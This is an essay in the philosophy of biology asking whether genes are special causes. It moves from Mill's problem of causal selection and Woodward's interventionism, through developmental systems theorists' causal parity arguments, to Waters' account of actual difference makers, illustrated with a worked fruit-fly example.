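# Are genes special causes? Actual difference makers, causal specificity and causal parity

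## Genes, causes and background conditions

Causal selection is the practice of citing some of an effect's many causes as its explanation and treating the rest as background. Biologists do this whenever they explain a trait by citing a gene, since every trait also depends on nutrients, enzymes, temperature and many other factors. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether the causal facts support this practice or whether it only reflects biologists' interests. The dispute is part of an older problem about causal selection in general, which philosophers usually trace to John Stuart Mill.

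### Mill's problem

Someone drops a burning cigarette in a forest and a fire starts. There would have been no fire without both the cigarette and the oxygen in the air, yet almost everyone says that the cigarette, not the oxygen, caused it. *Causal selection in context* (2025) takes this example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and asks what, apart from somebody's preference, could justify ranking one necessary factor above another.

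In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill argued that science has no ground for separating the cause of an effect from its conditions. He thought that an effect seldom follows from a single antecedent. When a man eats a certain dish and dies, people call the dish the cause. But his death followed from the meal together with his constitution, his state of health at the time and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere, and for Mill the real cause is the whole set. The meal looks special, he explained, because it was the event that came last and completed the set, while the other conditions were already in place. He denied that coming last brought it any closer to the effect. People also don't always name the last event. They may say that a stone sinks in water because the earth attracts it, or because it is denser than water. They may say that an army was surprised because the sentinel left his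 post, although his absence did not create the enemy. Mill called this way of choosing "capricious" and took it as the best evidence for his view.

Mill's word "capricious" is slightly misleading, because he goes on to describe a pattern in how people select causes. In a long footnote answering a reviewer, he says that speakers name the condition that the hearer may need to be told about. Nobody explains a poisoning by saying that the victim had bodily organs, but if Faust and Mephistopheles drank the same poison, Faust's having a body would be the condition to mention. The reviewer had proposed that the cause is whichever condition exerts active force. Mill's reply, which seems decisive, is that when a man's foot slips on a ladder, his weight is the force that brings him down, yet people still cite the slip. Mill gave selection no scientific standing because its pattern follows the purposes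 of a conversation.

According to Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré's core idea is that a necessary condition counts as a cause when it is either a voluntary act or something abnormal, meaning a departure from the usual state of the thing under inquiry. What counts as abnormal can change with the situation, or with the inquirer even when the facts stay the same. Oxygen is usually a background condition of a fire, but it becomes the cause in a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen. In Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India, the peasant blames the drought, while the World Food authority blames the government's failure to build up reserves and treats the drought as a mere condition. Anyone who wants an objective ground for selecting causes has to look for cases like the laboratory. Lipton still doubts that abnormality is the right notion, since the drought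 would explain the famine even in a country where droughts were the norm.

Psychologists have since tested such judgments. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, reviews experiments by Icard and colleagues in which two factors are both necessary for an outcome. People give the rarer factor the higher causal rating, so they rate lightning above dry leaves as the cause of a fire. They also give a higher rating to a factor that breaks a rule. If a professor and a staff member both take pens when only staff are allowed to, people blame the professor more for the shortage. Cheng and Novick found that people do not judge a factor to be a cause when it is always present, as oxygen nearly always is. Woodward concludes that selection is neither arbitrary nor capricious and often serves some goal, such as finding the best place to intervene. These findings are good evidence against Mill's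 description of selection as capricious, but weaker evidence against his main claim, because selection can be regular and still depend on our goals.

### Why genes make the problem acute

How biologists talk about genes matters more than how people talk about forest fires, because a great deal of research rests on it. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, puts Mill's puzzle in biological terms. Geneticists place genes in the foreground and the rest of the cell in the background, although other factors in the cell are just as necessary, even for something as close to the genes as the order of amino acids in a protein. Critics see a reductionist bias here if they hold the causal parity thesis, the claim that no principled causal difference sets genes apart from the other factors in development. Waters answers that there is such a difference and that it has to do with which causes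 actually vary.

None of these people thinks genes act alone. *Causal selection in context* describes an "interactionist consensus" that traits result from the interaction of many genetic and environmental factors. The disagreement is over how much to emphasize different causes, and that emphasis affects which ones biologists study.

The patterns found in everyday causal judgment give little support to the view that genes are special causes. A genome is a very clear case of a standing condition, since it is in place from fertilisation onwards and is hardly the last event that completes the set of conditions. Abnormality supports the view a little better. Ross, in *Explanation in Biology* (2024), gives sickle cell disease and Huntington's disease as typical cases in which biologists treat a gene as the main cause, and in both the patient carries an unusual variant. But biologists give DNA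 the same prominence when they explain how a healthy cell makes ordinary haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, where nothing is abnormal. If that prominence is justified, it must be for some other reason.

### The interventionist account

Waters, Woodward and their main critics all work within the interventionist account of causation that Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). It treats causes and effects as variables, which are properties that can take different values, such as a guinea pig's coat colour (brown, grey or black) or a gene variant (present or absent). X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y under some background conditions. In Ross's example, saying that a gene causes the brown coat means that changing the gene early in development would have produced a coat of another colour.

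An intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. The restriction is there to rule out mere correlation. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm because low air pressure produces both, and someone who turns the needle by hand gets no storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions on an intervention on X with respect to Y:

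- It alone sets the value of X, overriding whatever normally determines X.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a pill fails this condition if the act of treatment helps them and the drug does nothing.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those that lie on the path from X to Y.

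The intervention need not be one that humans can carry out. The moon's position counts as a cause of the tides, although nobody can move the moon, because we have good grounds for saying what the tides would do if it moved. The definition uses causal notions, so it cannot reduce causation to anything else. It is not viciously circular, because one can check that something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y.

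The causal effect of a change in X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is then the difference

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

where "do" marks a value set by an intervention. Apply this to the forest. Let the fire variable be 1 if there is a fire and 0 if there is none, and suppose it is 1 only when both the cigarette and the oxygen are present. With oxygen in the air, adding the cigarette takes the fire from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. With the cigarette burning on the ground, adding the oxygen also takes the fire from 0 to 1. The two effects are equal, and the calculation gives no reason to call either factor the cause and the other a condition.

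The account also includes invariance, the range of values and conditions over which a causal relation holds. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, illustrates it with Hooke's law, under which the force in a spring is proportional to how far one stretches it. The law holds over a certain range, beyond which the spring deforms and the relation no longer holds. The range for one variable may depend on the values of others. Some relations are far more invariant than others, and Woodward thinks we have good reason to value these because they carry over to new situations. But he regards a relation that holds over a narrow range as fully causal too.

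This theory is very permissive. It counts omissions as causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering would have saved it. By the same test, the Queen's failure to water the plant is also a cause, an example Woodward takes from Bebb and Beebee. Mill's absent sentinel qualifies too, although Mill held that an absence produces nothing. According to Northcott, Woodward's theory leaves "strict causal parity" among all the factors that would make a difference, and the list can be narrowed only by what is salient in a given context.

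That is true of necessary factors in general, but stating the effect precisely can shorten the list a little. Ross points out that a biologist usually wants to know why a coat is brown rather than black. Removing oxygen would kill the guinea pig, not turn it black. Oxygen is therefore a cause of the guinea pig being alive and having a coat, but not of the coat being one colour rather than another. Whether this precision is enough to set genes apart depends on how many other parts of a cell could also change which outcome occurs.

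Causal selection is different from another problem that is also described as finding "the" cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. We then have to explain why Suzy's throw was the cause although the bottle would have broken without it. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, calls this the problem of actual, or token, causation. Billy's throw did not break the bottle, whereas the oxygen did contribute to the fire. People's ratings of causes support this distinction. In experiments Woodward cites, which use simulated collisions with the same structure as the bottle case, people rate the cause that gets there first at the top of the scale and the pre-empted one at zero. In cases of selection, people typically rate both factors somewhere in between. RNA polymerase, an enzyme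 described below, contributes to its effect as the oxygen does, unlike Billy's throw.

Weber adds that causal selection in biology mainly concerns regularities, such as what DNA generally does in cells, rather than single events. Woodward's psychological evidence comes almost entirely from single events in ordinary life, and he leaves open how far people select causes in the same way when they make general claims. The findings on lightning and pens may therefore not explain how molecular biologists select causes.

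### How a cell makes a protein

Much of the debate concerns one effect, the order of amino acids in a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it can do. DNA is a long molecule with two paired strands. Each strand is a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. A gene, as the term is used here, is a stretch of DNA whose sequence corresponds to a product.

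RNA polymerase is the enzyme that moves along a gene and builds a strand of RNA by pairing each base on one DNA strand with its partner. RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA, with the base U in place of T. In bacteria, the new strand can serve directly as messenger RNA, which the cell uses as a template to build the protein. In animals, plants and fungi, the polymerase makes a primary transcript, a first RNA copy that still contains stretches with no counterpart in the protein. Splicing agents cut those stretches out and join the rest to form messenger RNA. For many genes, they can cut and join the same transcript in different ways, so one gene yields several products. Biologists call this alternative splicing.

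The messenger RNA then passes through a ribosome, a large molecular assembly that links amino acids into a chain. Each group of three bases, a codon, corresponds to one amino acid. One end of a transfer RNA pairs with a codon, and the other end holds an amino acid. Enzymes called aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases load each transfer RNA with its amino acid. The genetic code, which is the correspondence between codons and amino acids, therefore depends on both the transfer RNAs and these enzymes. Other enzymes may modify the chain after the ribosome has built it.

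In sickle cell disease, a change of one base in the gene for a haemoglobin chain turns the codon GAG in the messenger RNA into GUG. The transfer RNA that pairs with GUG carries valine, whereas the one for GAG carries glutamic acid, so the chain has one different amino acid, and the altered haemoglobin tends to clump when oxygen is low. The protein would have been the same if the codon had become GAA, because GAA also corresponds to glutamic acid.

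Every molecule involved in making a protein passes the interventionist test. Without the polymerase there is no transcript, and without the synthetases the ribosome soon runs out of loaded transfer RNAs. It is only roughly true, to put it in Ross's manner, that the machinery determines whether the cell makes a protein and the DNA determines which one. Splicing agents help determine which of several products a gene yields, and *Causal selection in context* notes that a change in the character of RNA polymerase would also alter the RNA sequence, although typical cells contain no such variation.

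Both sides can grant that biologists choose which effect to ask about according to their interests. They disagree about whether, once the effect is specified as the order of amino acids in a cell's proteins, DNA differs causally from the rest of this machinery or the only difference is in what interests us.

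## The case for parity between genes and other causes

Developmental systems theorists doubt that genes form a special class of causes. They take the reasons biologists give for treating genes as special and check whether those reasons also apply to a nest, a hormone or the contents of an egg. They argue that the reasons often do, and that anyone who accepts them for genes should then accept them for these other causes too.

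Developmental systems theory holds that a whole system of inherited resources builds an organism and that genes are only one part of it. The psychologist Susan Oyama laid the groundwork in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). The name came later, from a 1992 book on developmental psychology by Donald Ford and Richard Lerner. According to the encyclopedia article *Developmental Systems Theory* (2015), the name soon became attached to Oyama's critique of genetic information through a 1994 paper by the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray.

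### From instinct to developmental systems

The theory grew out of a dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, proposed identifying innate behaviours with a deprivation experiment. The experimenter raises an animal with no chance to learn a behaviour, and if the behaviour develops anyway, it counts as innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman published an influential critique in 1953. In *The Fearless Vampire Conservator*, Griffiths gives two of the findings that count against a clean division between innate and acquired behaviour. Rhesus monkeys raised without company fail to show their supposedly innate sexual behaviour as adults. A rat and a bird that go through identical conditioning learn very different things, so what an animal "acquires" also depends on its genes. For any behaviour, some genetic change would prevent it from developing,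 and so would some non-genetic change.

Nearly every biologist now accepts this, but Oyama complains that the acceptance changed too little. Many still think that an organism's form exists in advance, as information, and that the genes deliver it. In a passage Griffiths quotes, Oyama compares arguing against this idea to beating a phantom horse that keeps getting up again. She wants to eliminate the notion that "some influences are more equal than others".

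Oyama replaces genes plus environment with the developmental system, the whole mix of interacting things and influences that produces an organism's life cycle. This system includes the organism itself, which contributes to its own future. When two animals fight, for example, the outcome can change the loser's physiology, including the activity of its genes, and the animal enters its next interactions in that altered state. In *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, Griffiths and Stotz credit Lehrman with the underlying point that the organism at its current stage, rather than its set of genes, interacts with the environment.

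### Parity of reasoning, applied to inheritance

Oyama calls her method parity of reasoning, which she explains in *Evolution's Eye* (2000) with the proverb about sauce for the goose. One should apply a form of reasoning consistently, even where people do not usually apply it. Suppose someone holds that genes deserve special status because they have a certain feature. If another factor has that feature too, then either it deserves the same status or the feature was not really the reason. Oyama thinks such checks often reveal circular reasoning, in which the supposed justification for treating genes as special is a consequence of having already treated them that way.

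Inheritance is a good test of parity because it looks like the one role that obviously belongs to genes. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, Griffiths and Gray set out the reasoning behind the textbook definition of evolution as change in gene frequency. Natural selection needs variants that differ in fitness and that offspring inherit. Biologists presume that inheritance is genetic, so they define evolution as a change in genes. The definition therefore depends on that presumption, and so on what a factor has to do to count as inherited.

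On one view, offspring inherit whatever they receive from earlier generations and need for their development. This includes DNA, but also cytoplasmic gradients, which are uneven concentrations of molecules in the egg, left by the mother, that help determine which end of the embryo becomes the head. It also includes methylation patterns, which are patterns of small chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. Nests that parents build count too, as do the mounds in which male brush turkeys incubate eggs. On this view, genes are one of many inherited resources.

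A defender of genes can reply that this is too loose because what matters for evolution is the inheritance of differences. Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*, describes a stricter criterion from Weber's earlier work. A factor counts only if the organism copies it in a way that passes changes in it to future generations, and those changes affect the trait it helps to produce. This criterion excludes cytoplasmic gradients. If a badly fed mother leaves too little of some molecule in her eggs, her daughters, if well fed, would normally leave the usual amount in theirs. The criterion excludes most nests for the same reason, but it includes some methylation patterns. Stegmann cites well-documented cases in which non-genetic changes of this sort passed down the generations and affected the symmetry of flowers or several traits in mice.

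The defender could tighten the criterion again and require that the factor travel inside the germ cells, the egg and sperm. That excludes nests but not the methylation patterns, which travel on the DNA itself. The defender could also require that the factor be a DNA sequence. Only genes would meet that criterion, but "inherited" would then just mean "genetic" and could no longer be a reason for singling genes out. This is the circularity Oyama has in mind. She concludes that there is no principled way to restrict inheritance to genes or germ cells, whether inheritance means passing on resources for development or is defined by what makes a difference in populations.

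The example supports her, but the extent of parity differs greatly between the two criteria. Many other causes match genes on the loose criterion, but only a few methylation patterns and not much else do so on the strict one. Parity of reasoning can also defeat only particular reasons for privileging genes. It cannot show in advance that every reason will fail, so any new one deserves its own test.

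### What the theorists deny and what they grant

Parity theorists have said many times that causes play different roles in development, though their view is easily misread as denying this. Oyama, in *Causal Democracy and Causal Contributions in Developmental Systems Theory* (2000), says that causal symmetry amounts to more than the commonplace that development has many causes, and that it still leaves room for useful distinctions. Griffiths and Gray wrote in 1994 that there is much to say about the different roles of particular resources. In the same passage, which Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021) quote in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, they add that "there is nothing that divides the resources into two fundamental kinds."

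Parity theorists reject the idea that several traditional distinctions all put genes alone on one side, though each distinction might be defensible in some cases. On the traditional picture, genes carry information and everything else is material support. Genes are replicators, which are copied from one generation to the next, while organisms are interactors, which live or die in the world and so determine which replicators spread. Genes also control development, and other factors are under their control.

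Defenders of parity also argue from how causes combine. The biologist Richard Lewontin published this argument in 1974, and Griffiths calls this kind of interaction a critical element of the case for Oyama's approach. Suppose one variety of a plant grows to 10 centimetres in the cold and 30 in the warm, another grows to 30 in the cold and 10 in the warm, and both reach 20 at a middling temperature. If a gardener keeps all the plants in the cold, every difference in height matches a difference in variety. If the gardener keeps them all near the middling temperature, variety makes almost no difference, and the remaining differences come from small changes in temperature. The causal system is the same in both cases. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of a plant's height is due to its genes, because the effect of each factor depends on the value of the other.

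This is a strong argument against dividing up responsibility by percentages, but it supports parity less than it may seem to. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez argue that much of the debate rests on the mistaken inference that, because causes interact in complex ways, we cannot distinguish or compare their contributions. A template and an enzyme interact closely, for example, but a biochemist can still say how they differ.

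### Schaffner's worm

In *Genes, Behavior, and Developmental Emergentism*, the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner (1998) set out what he called the Developmentalist Challenge to claims that genes influence behaviour, and compared it with research on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which geneticists know unusually well. He summarised that research in eight rules, which relate genes to behaviour through complex networks of neurons that the environment also affects. He thought that some parts of the challenge withstood this evidence and others did not. He granted that genes are on a par with other molecules in one sense, since each is necessary for a trait and they are sufficient only together. But Stegmann sees a stronger claim emerging from Schaffner's discussion, that genes have no distinctive causal role. That claim would be hard to defend, because DNA, unlike enzymes, serves as a template.

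Griffiths and Knight (1998), in *What is the Developmentalist Challenge?*, replied that nobody held this view and called it a "strawman" parody of their position. They said that the empirical differences between DNA and, for instance, a cytoplasmic gradient are real but do not justify the metaphysical distinctions people have based on them. They also welcomed Schaffner's molecular detail because they thought it undercut the popular picture of genes as units that make a difference to traits, in which development is treated as a black box.

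In a second reply, *Wormwholes*, the biologists Gilbert and Jorgensen (1998) criticised the choice of animal. They pointed out that researchers had chosen and modified *C. elegans* to suit a reductionist programme. The theorists say that the richness of life produces diversity, and Gilbert and Jorgensen observed that worm researchers had sought out and eliminated that richness.

Griffiths and Knight's reply correctly clarifies who believes what, but it does not explain in what sense such different causes are "on a par". Gilbert and Jorgensen's point concerns the evidence. If a laboratory keeps its worms in nearly uniform conditions, mutations will account for most of the observed differences in behaviour, just as variety accounts for most of the differences in the cold garden. Schaffner's rules may be correct for those worms, but this would not show how far they apply to animals in varied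 surroundings.

### Seven theses under one name

Stegmann wrote his paper because critics and defenders of parity kept talking past each other in this way. He worries that parity may be inconsistent with accepting that DNA is a template and that DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds new DNA strands, is a catalyst. Accepting this seems to imply that the base sequence of the new strand depends on the old strand and not on the enzyme. He argues that how much of parity remains depends on which of seven parity theses one means.

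| Version | Claim about genes and other factors | Where developmental systems theorists stand |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Both are necessary for development | They accept it, as do their opponents |
| Causal indistinctness | They do not differ in what they contribute | They reject it |
| Millean parity | Both are causes, and causes do not differ in kind from conditions | Some accept it |
| Millean capriciousness | The same, and practical interests alone decide which cause people select | Lisa Gannett comes close to it |
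| No dichotomies | They do not form two groups that differ in information, replication and control all at once | Griffiths and Gray defend it |
| Informational parity | Any workable account on which genes carry information also covers non-genetic factors | Griffiths defends it |
| Distributive parity | Every kind of contribution that genes make, some other factor also makes, and the reverse | Some hold a weaker form |

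Interactionism is a truism, so a theory that claimed nothing more would not deserve its own name. Causal indistinctness is false, and the theorists themselves reject it. The serious disputes are about the other claims.

Weber had earlier drawn a simpler distinction between a strong and a weak version of parity. The strong version is causal indistinctness. The weak version allows that genes and other causes play different causal roles but denies that they differ categorically. Weber reasoned that a categorical difference would have to place them in different basic categories of being, and on the usual philosophical view causes do not divide that way. The weak version is then Mill's doctrine about causes and conditions applied to biology, which is how Stegmann classifies it. Weber objected that the weak version is not an empirical claim about development, because its truth depends on what causation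 is in general. This objection seems right, and it is awkward for theorists who present parity as a lesson from developmental biology.

Waters also attacks Millean parity, the argument that genes are one cause among many and all are equally causes, so nothing in the world justifies singling genes out. He thinks all parity arguments rest on this reasoning. Some theorists do reason this way. Stegmann finds it in Jason Robert's view that causal power lies in the relations among all the factors in development, not in any one class of them. But Griffiths does not. He told Stegmann that templates are the only factors that determine a product's sequence when mechanisms such as RNA editing, in which a cell alters the RNA after copying it, are absent. If Waters is right about a simple bacterial cell, Robert has something to give up but Griffiths has very little, because the disagreement with Griffiths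 is about cells that splice and edit their RNA.

Gannett goes further than Mill's doctrine requires, arguing that practical considerations, including the professional interests of molecular geneticists, direct the singling out of genes as causes. Stegmann finds this implausible for the copying of DNA. The cell adds an A to a new strand, rather than another base, because the old strand has a T at that point. DNA polymerase works the same way whichever base comes next, and an enzymologist's wish to call it "the" cause would not make the choice of base depend on it. The chemical rules of pairing do affect which base the cell adds, but biologists leave them in the background because they stay constant while the bases in the template vary. Biologists therefore seem to follow the principle of citing the varying factor that explains the contrast. Stegmann admits that this principle might itself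 rest on practical interests. If it does, the argument shows only that the selection of genes is not arbitrary, and Millean parity survives.

The no-dichotomies view best fits what Griffiths and Gray have written, and we can test it one layer at a time, starting with information. On the simplest account, one thing carries information about another if the two are reliably correlated. A gene for achondroplasia then carries information about short arms and legs. The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that a baby's environment carries information about growth in the same sense, since a malnourished baby will be underweight. More careful versions, on which a factor carries information if it changes the probability of an outcome, also apply to both genes and environment.

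Those who want to exclude the baby's diet can appeal to evolution. On teleosemantic accounts, a factor carries information about an outcome only if it evolved to produce that outcome. This excludes nearly everything in the external environment, because the seasons and the temperature did not evolve to produce their effects on embryos. Supporters of these accounts readily acknowledge that some non-genetic factors still qualify. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar has proposed another account, which he thinks covers only DNA, but Stegmann doubts that it does. Stegmann concludes that no existing account of information applies exclusively to genes, although some apply to very few other things. Informational parity is therefore correct as Griffiths states it. How much it matters depends on whether a handful of non-genetic carriers is enough to put genes "on a par" with other causes, a question its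 defenders tend to leave open.

Non-genetic factors can also control development, in one sense of the word. Biologists call the gene *eyeless* a master control gene because it sets off a cascade of around 2,500 other genes that the eye needs to develop. If control means having large effects of this kind, temperature also has it, since it determines the sex of many turtles, and so does the presence of predators, which changes the body form of water fleas. Stegmann describes a second sense of control that non-genetic factors may not share as easily. In an early automatic loom, each step of the weaving depended on the holes in a punched card and not on the previous step. A DNA or RNA template controls the assembly of a new molecule in this way, and Stegmann leaves open how many non-genetic factors do anything similar.

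Distributive parity is a broader thesis that covers every role DNA plays. Karola Stotz gives several examples of overlapping roles. Proteins and environmental factors both regulate genes, splicing and editing agents influence the sequence of an RNA, and some RNA molecules speed up reactions, which people once thought only proteins could do. Taken strictly, the thesis fails for proteins, because only they catalyse certain reactions, such as attaching a phosphate group to another molecule. It is closer to the truth for DNA. Weber listed 18 roles of DNA and thought that a few might prove unique, such as the fact that losing a single DNA molecule can kill a cell. Stegmann thinks the better-supported conclusion is that no other molecule combines all 18.

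This shows how modest Griffiths and Gray's view is, but does not refute it. A critic can agree that genes are not the only information carriers, replicators or controllers, and still maintain that DNA differs from RNA polymerase in one causal respect that explains why biologists cite DNA.

### The extended-replicator dispute

Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison made a friendlier objection in 1996. They accepted much of the evidence about non-genetic inheritance but denied that it called for a new theory. Richard Dawkins and David Hull had described evolution in terms of replicators and interactors, and their framework does not require every replicator to be a gene. Sterelny and colleagues suggested recognizing some non-genetic replicators alongside genes, so that evolution would be a competition within this extended class.

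Griffiths and Gray responded in 1997 with examples of resources that are not copied, an argument that Griffiths and Stotz retell. Some birds build a nest, some maintain one that an earlier generation built, and some live where tree holes serve as nests. Male scrub jays inherit territories from their fathers. The tree hole and the territory can be part of how the bird's way of life evolved, but they cannot be replicators, because they only persist and do not become more common when the birds that use them do well.

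Griffiths and Gray use host imprinting to answer a possible objection, that a territory is just part of the environment and what evolves is the behaviour that attaches an animal to it. In host imprinting, a parasite such as a cuckoo becomes attached to the kind of host that raised it. If two lineages of cuckoo have the same imprinting mechanism, but one started with a good host and the other with a poor one, the first will leave more descendants. The lineages differ in the host they return to in each generation, and that difference lasts even though the mechanisms behind the birds' behaviour are the same.

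Here, a relationship between bird and host passes down the generations. Griffiths and Gray think that calling this relationship a replicator, as a supporter of extended replicators might, reduces the concept to absurdity, because it treats a relationship as independent of the things it relates. They prefer to say that the whole life cycle repeats, re-establishing its links to hosts, holes and territories as it does so.

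The cuckoo case is a difficulty for Sterelny and colleagues because a change of host meets the demand that differences persist and affect success, but no object is copied. Their proposal does keep a distinction that the theorists risk losing. Stegmann shares Weber's worry that when "replication" covers anything that reliably recurs in development, it lumps together song learning in young birds, the inheritance of cell parts and the copying of DNA sequences. These work by different mechanisms, and an altered copy gives rise to further altered copies in only some of them. Both sides of this dispute agree that organisms inherit more than genes.

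### Gene-centred research as a method

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, holds roughly that one can accept causal parity and still put genes first in the laboratory. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez describe him as defending a "causal democracy" in development while keeping the ordinary distinction between genes and environment. According to Griffiths, Kitcher's practical argument is that a researcher who finds a stretch of DNA that correlates with a behaviour in certain environments can use it to begin tracing the molecular pathways that produce the behaviour. Kitcher expects the importance of non-genetic factors to become clear once those pathways are worked out. He also thinks that developmental systems theory gives researchers nothing they can use, and that calls for a radically new biology will only alienate them. Waters has also defended the attention that genes receive, on methodological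 as well as causal grounds.

Oyama accepts that all research limits what it studies, and that concentrating on one level for a particular purpose is legitimate so long as the researcher eventually puts the findings back into context. Griffiths doubts that this step happens reliably. He reports a survey in which biologists who endorsed informational descriptions of the gene tended to take less interest in how context affects gene activity. He calls the result preliminary, and a correlation cannot show which attitude produces the other. His better reply to Kitcher is that the kind of research tradition Kitcher finds missing already exists. Developmental psychobiologists such as Lehrman had been studying how experience and physiology shape behaviour for decades, and the theory began as an attempt to state the principles behind their work.

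That reply refutes the charge that the theory is useless, though genes may still be the easier place to start. Kitcher's case for starting with them does not depend on any causal difference between genes and other factors. Mutations are easy to find and to track through a breeding experiment, so a biologist could have good reason to begin with one even if DNA and RNA polymerase were causally alike in every respect. The convenience of starting with genes is therefore not evidence of a causal difference.

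## Waters: causes that account for actual differences

Waters thinks biologists have a causal reason for citing genes as well as a practical one. In many of the populations they study, genes vary while most of the other necessary factors stay the same. He calls a cause an actual difference maker if its actual variation in a population accounts for actual variation in the effect. A potential difference maker would change the effect if it varied, but accounts for none of the actual variation in that population. When we compare burned and unburned patches of a forest, for example, dropped cigarettes may be an actual difference maker, while oxygen is only a potential one because every patch had it.

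### The definitions

Waters starts from Woodward's test for causation and adds conditions about a population. In Weber's restatement, X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population p if and only if:

- (i) X causes Y in Woodward's sense.
- (ii) Y actually varies among the individuals in p.
- (iii) "X causes Y" holds across all the values that other variables actually take in p.
- (iv) The actual variation in X fully accounts for the actual variation in Y.

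"Fully accounts" has three parts:

- (a) Individuals in p with the same X value have the same Y value.
- (b) If an intervention gave every individual the X value that one of them already had, their Y values would no longer differ.
- (c) There is no other variable Z for which the following is true: giving one or more individuals a Z value that some individual in p already had would change Y values.

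The conditions for being *an* actual difference maker are weaker. Clauses (i) and (ii) are unchanged. Under (iii), the relation only has to hold over part of the range of values that other variables actually take. Under (iv), the variation in X only has to "partially account" for the variation in Y, which means that giving one or more individuals an X value already found in p would change Y values. (Weber's text has "the value of p" here, evidently a slip for "the value of X".) A cause that passes Woodward's test but meets neither set of conditions is a potential difference maker.

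Waters identifies actual difference makers mainly by requiring that an intervention change a factor only to a value that already occurs in the population. The interventions are hypothetical, as they are for Woodward. A factor with the same value in every individual has no other value to change to, so it cannot be an actual difference maker, even if it is necessary for the effect.

### A stock of fruit flies

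Northcott retells Waters' example from classical genetics in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* Geneticists studied a stock of fruit flies whose eyes differed in colour. Many factors would have changed a fly's eye colour, but only one gene varied in the stock, so that gene is the actual difference maker. Waters' claim is only about what accounts for the difference between the flies, not about what the gene is for. In his 2007 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Molecular Genetics*, Waters notes that mutations in the fly gene called *purple* affect several visible traits besides eye colour.

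An invented case shows how the clauses work. Suppose a fly has red eyes if it carries the normal variant of a gene and its food contains a certain nutrient, and purple eyes otherwise. The table gives the eye colours of four flies when all of them get the nutrient (uniform food) and when only two do (mixed food).

| Fly | Gene variant | Eyes on uniform food | Nutrient in mixed food | Eyes on mixed food |
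|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | normal | red | yes | red |
| B | normal | red | no | purple |
| C | mutant | purple | yes | purple |
| D | mutant | purple | no | purple |

On uniform food, the gene meets every condition for being *the* actual difference maker:

- (i) Fly A would have had purple eyes if it had carried the mutant variant, so the gene causes eye colour.
- (ii) Eye colour varies among the flies.
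- (iii) No other relevant factor varies, so nothing in the group could disturb the relation.
- (iv)(a) Flies with the same variant have the same eye colour.
- (iv)(b) If all four had the normal variant, all would have red eyes, and if all had the mutant one, all would have purple eyes.
- (iv)(c) Every fly already gets the nutrient, so giving one fly another's level of it would change nothing. The same is true of anything else that is uniform across the group.

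The nutrient passes Woodward's test just as the gene does, because fly A would have had purple eyes without it. But when all the flies eat the same food, they all get the nutrient, so it is not even *an* actual difference maker among them.

On mixed food, the gene is no longer *the* actual difference maker. It makes no difference to flies that lack the nutrient, so it fails the strict version of (iii). It fails (a) because A and B have the same variant and different eyes. It fails (b) because giving every fly the normal variant would leave A and C with red eyes and B and D with purple ones. It fails (c) because adding the nutrient to B's food would turn B's eyes red. The gene still counts as *an* actual difference maker, since C would have had red eyes with the normal variant. So does the nutrient, since B would have had red eyes with it.

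The definitions do not favour genes as such. The gene works in the same way on both diets, but when only flies A and B are compared on mixed food, the nutrient is *the* actual difference maker and the gene is only a potential one.

A perfect correlation between gene and trait is not enough either. Suppose only the two normal flies get the nutrient. Flies with the same variant then have the same eye colour, so (a) holds. But (b) fails, because the mutant flies lack the nutrient and giving them the normal variant would not turn their eyes red. (c) also fails, because A's eyes would have been purple without the nutrient.

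The same goes for Lewontin's plants, where variety is the actual difference maker for height in the cold garden but not near the middling temperature. Because Waters only asks which causes account for the differences in a particular population, he can accept Lewontin's conclusion about percentages. But this leaves him open to Northcott's objection that the choice of population partly determines which cause is picked out.

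### A cause in the middle of a chain

Clause (c) causes a problem when one cause acts through another. Suppose the fly's gene affects its eyes through an enzyme, and the mutant variant produces a faulty form of it. On uniform food, the enzyme then varies with the gene. Replacing C's faulty enzyme with A's working one would turn C's eyes red. Since the enzyme is a different variable from the gene, clause (c) as Weber states it, taken literally, rules out the gene as *the* actual difference maker. It also rules out the enzyme, because changing the gene would change the eyes too. Genes nearly always act through something that varies with them, so on this reading hardly any gene would be *the* actual difference maker for anything.

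One way to repair the clause is to hold X fixed while intervening on Z. The gene then no longer disqualifies the enzyme, because it can affect the eyes only through the enzyme. But the enzyme still disqualifies the gene, so only the last varying link before the effect qualifies. The repaired clause fits one thing Weber reports about bacteria, that DNA is the actual difference maker for messenger RNA and messenger RNA is the actual difference maker for protein. It does not fit the fruit fly case, where it would select the enzyme, or perhaps the eye pigment itself, but not the gene.

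The alternative is to exempt any Z that lies on the same causal path as X. The gene then qualifies, but so does the enzyme, and "the actual difference maker" can refer to several causes along one path. One of Weber's sentences also fits this reading: it says that DNA and messenger RNA together are the actual difference maker for protein sequence. This seems the better option, since the fly example requires it. With this exemption, actual difference making cannot explain why a geneticist cites the gene rather than the enzyme. But it still separates both from the nutrient that every fly gets, and Waters mainly wanted to separate causes from background conditions of that sort.

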